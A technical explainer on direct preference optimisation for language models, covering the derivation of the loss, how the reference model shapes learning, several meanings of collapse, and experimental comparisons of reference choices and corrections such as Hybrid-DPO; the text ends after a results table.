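# Direct preference optimisation: dependence on the reference model and collapse onto narrow outputs

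## What DPO optimises and where the reference model enters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one. It is used in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with less computation. RLHF uses the picks to train a second network, the reward model, and then trains the language model by trial and error to score well with it. DPO skips both steps and fits the language model directly to the picks with an ordinary classification loss. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert dates its wide adoption to the autumn of 2023, when developers had worked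 out suitable data and settings and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 appeared.

DPO uses two copies of a language model. Training changes one of them, the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The other, the reference model, stays frozen. DPO scores each response by how far its probability under the policy has moved from its probability under the reference, so the outcome depends on the reference. A poor reference or a narrow set of comparisons can leave the policy producing only a few kinds of response, or strange ones. Both problems stem from how the loss is derived.

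### Preference pairs and two KL divergences

DPO follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in example responses. The SFT model normally serves as both the policy's starting point and the reference model. The next step is to collect preference data, in which a judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The pick is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both responses, but teams that reuse a public dataset often train on responses from some other model.

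DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, to relate the judge's picks to numerical rewards. The model assumes that every response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the judge picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

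The other ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over samples y from P. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference:

- Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own samples. It is large when the policy often produces something that the reference would rarely produce.
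- Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's samples. It is large when the policy has all but dropped something that the reference often produces.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the policy that earns the most reward without straying too far from the reference. For a single prompt (training averages over many), it maximises

average of r(y) over the policy's samples − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

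The number β is the KL coefficient, and a larger β means a stronger pull to the reference. Since the reverse KL is itself an average over the policy's samples, both terms fit under one average, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, repairs that. What remains is the KL divergence from the policy to the normalised denominator, minus log Z, which no choice of policy can alter. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

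π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy, π_opt, is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. By the same argument, any policy π falls short of the best attainable value of the objective by exactly β times KL(π ‖ π_opt), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states.

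Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model favours A, which is bad. B and C are equally good, but the reference model rarely produces C.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.17 | under 0.0001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Lowering β pushes the probability of A towards zero. B and C keep the reference's ratio of 3 to 1 in both columns because their equal rewards multiply their probabilities by equal factors. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the reverse KL of the optimum rises from 0.39 to 0.92. It can go no higher in this example, because once the policy has stopped sampling A, there is no more probability to move from A to B and C. The forward KL rises from 0.47 to 5.1, because it is averaged over the reference's samples, and 60% of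 those are still A.

So far this is standard RLHF theory, and older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Substitute the formula for both rewards and Z cancels. With y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response, the probability of the judge's pick becomes

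σ( β log( π_opt(y_c)/π_ref(y_c) ) − β log( π_opt(y_r)/π_ref(y_r) ) )

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). In the example at β = 0.5, the optimum gives A an implicit reward of −0.63 and B and C 0.37 each. These values all differ from the true rewards by the same constant, so the gap of 1 between A and the other two is correct. For a long response, the implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, as *From r to Q* (2024) shows.

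A rearrangement shows what the reference contributes. The expression inside σ equals β times the difference between two margins: the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, less the same margin under the reference. The second of these is the reference margin, a fixed number for each pair. The gradient shows its role even more plainly. For each pair it is

−β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r) ]

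where w is σ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and the reference does not occur in it at all. It enters only through the weight w. When training starts, policy and reference are identical, every implicit reward is zero, and w is ½ for every pair, whether the reference ranked that pair well or badly. As the implicit rewards separate in the right order, w shrinks; at a gap of 3 it is below 0.05 and the pair has nearly stopped contributing. So the reference sets, pair by pair, the point from which DPO counts progress. The weight matters in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, the model could degenerate.

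The first DPO experiments made a strong case for the method. GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, with a classifier providing the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, reward was plotted against reverse KL from the reference model. DPO reached higher reward at every KL value than PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the preference pairs for the sentiment task were sampled from the reference model, which is the most favourable case for DPO.

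### What the loss leaves open

The derivation starts from the exact optimum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the policy can be any distribution and that the reference gives every response some probability. The log-ratio equals the reward up to a constant only for π_opt. A policy in the middle of training is not π_opt, and *f-PO* (2024) makes this point about the early steps in particular. The loss also contains no measured KL term and depends only on log-ratios at the responses in the dataset.

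The three-response example shows how much room that leaves. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, with so many judgements that B wins exactly 73% of them, as its reward gap implies. At β = 0.5, the loss is then at its minimum whenever B is about 3.7 times as likely as A. The true optimum (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) satisfies this, but so does a policy that gives A 0.02, B 0.08 and C 0.90. Both have the same loss because no pair contains C, and this would hold even if C were gibberish rather than a good response. On the original objective, the optimum scores 0.63, the second policy 0.08, and the untouched reference 0.40. A policy that fits the DPO loss perfectly can therefore do worse than the untrained reference on the objective from which DPO is derived.

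*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that because the normaliser Z cancels, the optimal policy is undefined when there are too few comparisons. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the forward KL of a DPO policy can be arbitrarily large when the data do not cover the outputs the policy may produce.

Real datasets usually hold one judgement per pair rather than a 73% majority. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for pairs that share no responses. A single judgement with none opposing it implies an infinite reward gap, so the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The chosen response needs only some probability above zero, so nearly all the mass may sit on responses that occur nowhere in the data. β can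 slow the approach to such a solution but does not change where the minimum lies. The proof assumes that each response has its own free parameter, which is not true of any language model. In a network, responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one response also raises that of similar responses, and training starts at the reference model and takes small, finite steps. These properties of the network and the optimiser prevent this outcome in many real runs, but the loss itself does not guarantee that.

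Shared parameters can prevent the network from expressing the true reward as a log-ratio. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then fits the nearest reward the network can express, and that the number of comparisons of each kind determines which reward is nearest. In one example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter that can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, fitting them makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The average reward ends below the reference's, even though the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The example is tiny and the analysis holds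 only close to the reference, but it shows that more clean data of the same kind need not help. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a compatible result by showing that, in a simplified setting, the RLHF and DPO losses differ only in the direction of a KL divergence and have the same optimal policy, but that this agreement can break once the policy is restricted.

Suppose, finally, that the policy does reach the exact optimum. It may still prefer the wrong response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point to the relation

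optimal policy's margin = reference margin + reward gap / β

In the example the reference margin for B over A is log(0.30/0.60), about −0.69. At β = 0.5 the reward gap adds 2 to this margin, making B clearly more probable than A. At β = 2 it adds only 0.5, and the optimum still gives A 0.48 and B 0.39. This relation describes the RLHF optimum, and a policy that fits the DPO loss exactly has the same margin, so Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent in such cases. If this is a flaw, both methods share it, because β keeps the policy near a reference that gives A more probability. The relation does establish that a falling DPO loss doesn't prove that the policy itself ranks the pair correctly. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports tests on held-out pairs of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral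 model trained at β = 0.1. The implicit reward ranked the better response first in 72% of pairs, while the policy's own probabilities did so in just under 50%, up from 43.5% before training.

### The same objective by sampling

Reinforcement learning optimises the same objective without assuming that the policy is already optimal. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A developer first fits a reward model to the preference pairs. Then the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each score. PPO makes responses more likely if their penalised score is higher than expected and less likely otherwise, clips the size of each update, and repeats the cycle with fresh samples. It trains another network, a critic, to estimate the expected score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*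 (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists successors, such as GRPO, that don't use a critic.

If the policy with 0.90 on C is trained in this loop, again at β = 0.5, nine samples in ten are C. Each has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.10, for a total of −0.10. The rare samples of A and B each total 1.67, because the policy produces them far less often than the reference does. The update therefore moves probability from C back to A and B. The DPO loss would have left this policy unchanged, because it is already at its minimum. The correction does require a sensible score for C, which a reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B has to extrapolate. The KL penalty requires no extrapolation, because it is computed from the probabilities of responses that the policy has actually produced.

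### Three things called collapse

Writers on DPO use the word "collapse" for at least three different events, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen responses during training. The loss rewards only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced the effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. Much of the mass went to variants such as lower-case "yes", so they call this case benign. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and tokens for "Yes" were among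 those that gained, which they call catastrophic. The loss curve looks healthy in both cases.

Probability can also move to responses outside the data, as Fisch and colleagues describe and as C, at 0.90, illustrates. This often accompanies displacement, since probability that leaves both members of a pair has to go somewhere, but the two are measured separately. The lost probability may go to a paraphrase or to another response in the dataset. A chosen response can also gain probability while some unseen response gains far more.

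Mode collapse, the third use, is a loss of variety among good outputs. A policy that answers every request for a poem with the same excellent sonnet has collapsed in this sense, even if its chosen responses all gained probability. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL constraint with preventing this, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that in common settings the objective's optimum is itself collapsed. Reverse KL is known for mode seeking, meaning that a policy that minimises it can settle on one high-probability region of its target and ignore the others. This tendency need not do harm, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits it with preserving the breadth of what a model already knows. GX-Chen and colleagues object to the target itself, where probability depends exponentially on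 reward, so small differences in reward can become large differences in probability. If C's reward is 1.1 instead of 1, B is still slightly more likely than C at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 C is about 7,000 times as likely as B. Responses with exactly equal rewards, as when a checker marks answers simply right or wrong, keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. With the original rewards, C's probability therefore cannot exceed a quarter at any value of β, even under perfect optimisation by DPO or reinforcement learning.

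## Choosing the reference model

Most teams running DPO use a frozen copy of the SFT model that training starts from as the reference. This causes a problem on every pair where the SFT model gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one, because the reference margin controls how long DPO keeps learning from the pair. It causes another problem when the SFT model would very rarely write anything like the responses in the dataset. A stronger reference model can help with the first problem, but it also ruined some runs in the main experiment on the subject.

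### How learning fades on pessimistic pairs

Written in terms of the two margins, the weight of a pair in the DPO gradient is

w = σ( −β · (policy margin − reference margin) )

A pair is pessimistic when its reference margin is negative. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, it also ranks the pair wrongly at first. Training then raises the policy margin, which shrinks w even while the margin is still negative.

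Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. But its margin is already 2 above the reference margin, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to σ(−2), or 0.119. Without the reference term, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.731, and would stay above 0.5 until the policy ranked the pair correctly.

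The example owes much of its force to β = 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the same margins give a weight of 0.45 with the reference and 0.52 without it, which is hardly a difference at all. What counts is β multiplied by the reference margin. At the moment when the policy finds both responses equally likely, the weight has fallen to σ(β × reference margin):

| Reference margin | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
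|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| −30 | under 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| −300 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Real sequences can have margins much larger than 3, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If each token lowers the log-probability by about 1 (a probability of 37%), a chosen response that is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-probability about 30 lower. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) print some of the hardest pairs they found for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. These extreme cases have reference margins between −419 and −458. In one, the rejected response is "You're welcome." and the chosen response is a long paragraph on how to pick a VPN service, to which any language model would assign a lower probability.

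So a negative reference margin partly reflects length. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit threads, Chen and colleagues found that open models gave the preferred response the higher total log-probability in only 23% to 25% of pairs. When log-probabilities were averaged per token, the figure rose to between 41% and 45%. Length differences are also large in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several language models' responses to some 60,000 prompts. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two responses in a pair differ in length by an average of 46.5% of the longer one's length.

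A better reference model makes pessimistic pairs less common but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues computed the reference margin of every training pair in UltraFeedback under three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, an SFT model, and a model they had trained further with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The share of pessimistic pairs was lower under the stronger models, but it was still about 45% under the SimPO model. Yuan and colleagues used total log-probabilities, while SimPO trains on per-token averages, so some of that 45% may be pairs with long chosen responses that the SimPO model ranks correctly by per-token average. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, treats a negative reference margin as zero.

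Whether the fading is "premature" depends on the goal. The optimal policy's margin exceeds the reference's by only the reward gap divided by β, so in the example with β = 1, a lead of 2 is exactly right if judges would pick the chosen response 88% of the time. A policy that stops there has solved the DPO optimisation problem, and if its margin is still negative, the cause is the reference or a β that is too large for it. The fading can also help when a label is wrong and the reference disagrees with it, because, as Yuan and colleagues concede, stronger learning on that pair amplifies the error.

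### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured how often DPO corrects the reference model's mistakes. Their metric is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, with three random seeds each, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between assistant responses. They tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. The loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

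They explain this with a theorem. The model ranks a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is no higher than −log σ(−β × reference margin). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −3 becomes correctly ranked once its loss drops to 0.55, which is easy to reach. With a reference margin of −30, the loss must drop to 0.05. The theorem holds in every run because it only rearranges the loss function, and it shows how the average loss can fall a great deal while hardly any rankings change.

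Premature satisfaction can't be the only cause, though. The three hardest pairs for Pythia-2.8B ended training with losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, averaged over three seeds. All are above 0.69, so the policy had become worse than the reference on these pairs. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, which is close to the maximum DPO can give a pair. The policy still got worse on that pair, presumably because updates from the other pairs pushed the shared parameters the opposite way.

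DPO also barely changes the ranking accuracy of published models. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses, the SFT version of Zephyr-7B has a ranking accuracy of 41.5% and the DPO version 42.1%. For Tülu 2 7B, the figures are 41.9% and 42.1%. Chen and colleagues compare such figures with the accuracy of a perfectly optimised policy, which they compute from the reference margin and the share of raters who preferred each response. For both DPO models, the median ideal accuracy over values of β from 0.01 to 10 is 99%.

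That comparison overstates the failure. Developers trained Zephyr and Tülu 2 on UltraFeedback, not on AlpacaFarm's judgements, so part of the gap is a failure to generalise to another dataset. The ideal is also set too high. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the odds in favour of their choice at 1,000 to 1, but four raters who each had an 80% chance of preferring the better response would all choose it 41% of the time. The training runs on HH-RLHF are better evidence because they cover pairs the models had trained on, although they use only one dataset.

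The inertia also depends on β. Liu and colleagues' Mistral policy ranked just under half of held-out pairs correctly at β = 0.1 and 60.5% at β = 0.01.

Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better responses. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with those of the reference model. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They then multiplied the reference margin in the loss by factors between 0 and 2 and trained a model at each setting. The two measures moved together only when the factor was 1.25 or more, which gives the reference more influence than in ordinary DPO. Forcing the policy to reverse every wrong ranking is therefore a poor goal. As Chen and colleagues also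 conclude, starting with a reference model that gets more of the rankings right avoids the conflict.

### Swapping in a stronger reference

The DPO loss does not require the reference to be the model from which training starts. Liu and colleagues tested different references by training two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, the Mistral-7B model behind Zephyr and Tülu 2 7B, which descends from Llama-2. They trained for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The references were each model itself and two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own.

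Before DPO, Mistral-7B scored 7.57 and Tülu 2 scored 8.50. With themselves as references, and the best β for each, they reached 16.25 and 10.46. The stronger references, which score 20.55 (Mistral-Instruct) and 34.40 (Llama-3) themselves, gave these results:

| Model and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct | 18.74 | **20.25** | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
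| Mistral-7B with Llama-3-70B | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | **15.37** | 11.70 |
| Tülu 2 with Mistral-Instruct | 7.61 | **7.85** | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Tülu 2 with Llama-3-70B | 9.79 | **11.17** | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

With Mistral-Instruct as the reference model, Mistral-7B scored 4 points higher than in the usual set-up, but Tülu 2 scored lower than it had before DPO, and three of the five Tülu runs broke down. Llama-3-70B is by far the strongest of these models, yet Mistral-7B did slightly worse with it as the reference than with Mistral-7B itself, while Tülu 2 did slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, which probably means a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral-Instruct, they say, shares a base model with Mistral-7B, and Tülu 2 and Llama-3 both come from the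 Llama line.

The experiment provides good evidence that a strong reference can do serious harm, since three degenerate runs and a fall below the starting score are not noise. It gives much weaker support to the claim that model family determines whether a strong reference helps or harms. The gain for Tülu 2 with Llama-3 is 0.71 points, while a simple binomial estimate puts the standard error of a win rate near 11% on 804 prompts at 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues also picked the best β on the benchmark itself, so every "best" score includes some luck. Without the Tülu–Llama result, the theory has one clear success, Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. Those two models share a size and tokenizer as well as a family, so the result can't show which of these matters. Tülu 2 and Llama-3 differ in tokenizer, size and generation, so it is hard to call them compatible. Liu and colleagues offer compatibility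 as a possible explanation after the fact, and they did not measure how similar the models were.

A plausible mechanism is that the reference in effect selects which pairs the policy learns from. When the policy and reference start out different, the weights are no longer ½ at the first step. At β = 1, a pair on which the reference margin exceeds the policy's by 5 gets a weight of 0.99, and a pair on which it falls short by 5 gets 0.01. If the two models are closely related, the differences between their margins may mostly reflect what the stronger one has learned about quality. For unrelated models, differences in style, length and tokenization could easily outweigh that. A small β would weaken the selection and make the choice of reference matter less. This fits the Mistral-7B runs, where the gap between the two stronger references is 10.7 points at β = 1 and only 1.8 at β = 0.01. It does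 not fit the Tülu runs, which broke down with Mistral-Instruct at exactly the small values of β where the choice of reference should matter less.

Another reading is that the model learns to imitate a strong reference. The optimal policy is the reference reweighted by reward, and the reweighting is far milder at β = 1 than at 0.01. Mistral-7B scored 20.25 after training with a reference that scored 20.55. Liu and colleagues also ran DPO again from the SFT model, using their best DPO-trained Mistral-7B, which scored 16.24, as the reference. The new model scored 16.75 at best, again at β = 1. Both results are close to the reference's own score. A team that has Mistral-Instruct might do as well by using it as the starting model, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

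Later work supports the narrower claim that a better version of the same model makes a better reference. Pan and colleagues trained an SFT model with DPO or SimPO, froze the result as the reference, and then trained the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tuned the settings separately for each method. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the last column, the reference is the DPO model from the middle column.

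| Starting model | DPO, SFT reference | DPO, DPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base, after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 |

Here the new policy beats its reference in all four cases, so imitation can't explain all of the gain. Extra training doesn't explain it either, at least for Llama-3.2-3B, where two epochs of ordinary DPO used as much compute and scored 11.0 and 35.2. The largest improvement came with a SimPO-trained reference, which raised the Llama base model's score to 18.1, compared with 13.1 for SimPO alone. As in Liu and colleagues' runs, the best β was generally larger with the improved reference, rising from 0.005 to 0.2 for the Qwen base model. Results on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, were slightly less consistent, and the Qwen base model fell from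 33.1 to 32.6 with the DPO-trained reference.

Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to better weighting of the pairs, and report that the weights are higher on average after training. That is weak support, because a reference with larger margins produces higher weights by construction. In a more informative test, they split UltraFeedback into two halves and trained a Qwen2.5-3B reference on each. A new policy trained on the first half scored 13.9 with the reference from the same half, 12.9 with the reference from the other half, and 11.6 with ordinary DPO. A policy trained on the second half scored 14.1, 13.8 and 13.9 respectively, so there was almost no gain. Two references trained from the same starting model in much the same way can therefore differ in usefulness, though not by much.

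Yuan and colleagues' ablations show a similar result. Their full method uses a SimPO-trained reference from the same family. Replacing it with the SFT reference lowered the length-controlled score from 34.7 to 29.3 for Llama-3-8B base and from 49.5 to 45.3 for the instruction-tuned version, though the instruction-tuned version's raw win rate hardly changed (46.2 to 45.9). Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tried a reference from another family, so their results don't further test the compatibility explanation discussed by Liu and colleagues.

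### When the reference and the data do not match

A capable reference model may still be a poor match for the dataset. This happens easily with public preference data, because other models wrote the responses. The reference then gives both responses in a pair very low probability, and the loss adjusts the policy's probabilities for texts it would almost never produce. The effect on the texts it does produce depends on how this training generalises.

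The usual precaution is to run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO and use the result as both the starting model and the reference. This does not correct pessimistic pairs, in which the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They were not surprised, because SFT gives no signal about which of two responses is worse. Chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt are often similar, so training on one is likely to raise the probability of the other as well. If SFT helps, it does so by moving the reference towards the kind of text in the pairs.

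In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested a step of this kind on SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They labelled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their first reference model was Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For the second, they trained this model further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. The dataset's evaluation models, which were not used in training, scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

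| Model | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, no preference training | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

With the mismatched reference, DPO made the model somewhat safer but less helpful than it had been before preference training. Further SFT added 16.4 points of safety and more than reversed the loss of helpfulness. PPO was nearly perfectly safe with either model, but the further SFT made it more helpful too. PPO learns from responses the policy generates, so a mismatch between the reference and a fixed set of pairs harms it less.

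It is hard to tell how much of DPO's gain comes from the reference model. Xu and colleagues write that they used the new SFT model as the reference and trained DPO again from scratch, which doesn't make clear whether the policy also started from the new model. If it did, some of the 16.4 points may come from SFT on safe responses. The new SFT model's safety rate before DPO would have settled the question, but the comparison doesn't include it. This matters less for someone planning a run, since the usual practice is to change the reference and the policy's starting model together.

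The preference data was a larger problem than the reference. When Xu and colleagues also removed pairs in which both responses had the same safety label, the safety rate rose from 71.8% to 95.8%, though helpfulness fell somewhat. They also tried fitting the data to the model instead of the model to the data. They sampled new responses from the SFT model, labelled them with a reward model, trained with DPO, and repeated the cycle with the latest policy as the new reference. Safety was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness stayed near −3, well below PPO's, so a closer match between reference and data did not make DPO and PPO perform equally.

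### Checks on a candidate reference

Most of these checks need only one pass of the frozen model over the preference data, and the log-probabilities from that pass can be stored for training. The cut-offs follow from the weight formula, but none of the studies above tested them as rules.

1. Compute the reference margin of every pair, both in total and per token, and multiply the total by the planned β. Where the product is below −3, the weight will have dropped under 5% by the time the policy ranks the pair correctly. A large share of such pairs calls for a smaller β or a better reference. If most of them are pessimistic only in total and not per token, the cause is length, and a stronger reference may change little.

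2. Read some of the most pessimistic pairs. Where the label looks wrong, the reference is doing its job, and the pair should go.

3. Let the candidate answer a few hundred of the dataset's prompts, and compare the per-token log-probability of its own answers with that of the chosen responses. The chosen responses will normally score lower, but if they score far lower, or look different in length and format, the reference doesn't match the data. Run SFT on the chosen responses or collect new pairs from the model's own samples, then measure again.

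4. If the reference is not the starting model, compare their margins pair by pair. Differences that exceed 5 after multiplication by β mean that DPO will ignore some pairs from the first step and give others nearly full weight. Read examples of both kinds to see whether the selection follows quality or merely style. Try larger values of β than usual, up to at least 1, and choose among them on prompts that are not part of the final benchmark.

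5. Run the ordinary set-up as a control, with the starting model as its own reference, its own search for β and the same total compute. Score the candidate reference on the same prompts. If it is no larger than the policy and scores as well as the finished model, it is probably the better place to start training.

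## Correcting, updating or removing the reference

A team without a better reference model can still change how the loss uses the one it has. Hybrid-DPO sets the reference margin to zero wherever it is negative. Other methods replace the reference during training or remove it. All of these methods weaken the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the starting model, so something else has to keep the outputs from degrading.

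### Correcting the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues designed Hybrid-DPO to prevent premature satisfaction. It changes one term of the DPO loss:

−log σ( β · (policy margin − max(0, reference margin)) )

They shorten the name to HyPO, which is also the abbreviation of a different method from 2024, Hybrid Preference Optimization.

When the reference ranks a pair correctly, this method is the same as ordinary DPO. When the reference favours the rejected response (a pessimistic pair), the reference term drops out of the loss, and the pair's gradient weight stays above ½ until the policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. For a pair with a reference margin of −30 at β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.5 when the policy gives both responses equal probability. DPO's weight at that point is 0.05.

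The change also moves the optimum. In the earlier three-response example, B and C are equally good, but the reference makes B three times as likely. If judges compare the two many times and split evenly, DPO keeps this ratio of 3. Hybrid-DPO subtracts a margin of log 3 when the judge picks B and nothing when the judge picks C, so its loss is lowest when the log-ratio is halfway between 0 and log 3. B is then √3, or about 1.7, times as likely as C. This makes the outputs more varied in this case, but minimising the loss no longer gives the RLHF optimum, and β is no longer strictly a KL coefficient.

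Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, after SFT | 22.6 / 7.9 | 27.3 / 11.2 | 32.8 / 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 38.9 / 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B base, after SFT | 24.3 / 23.0 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 34.7 / 33.5 |
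| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 | 49.5 / 35.2 |

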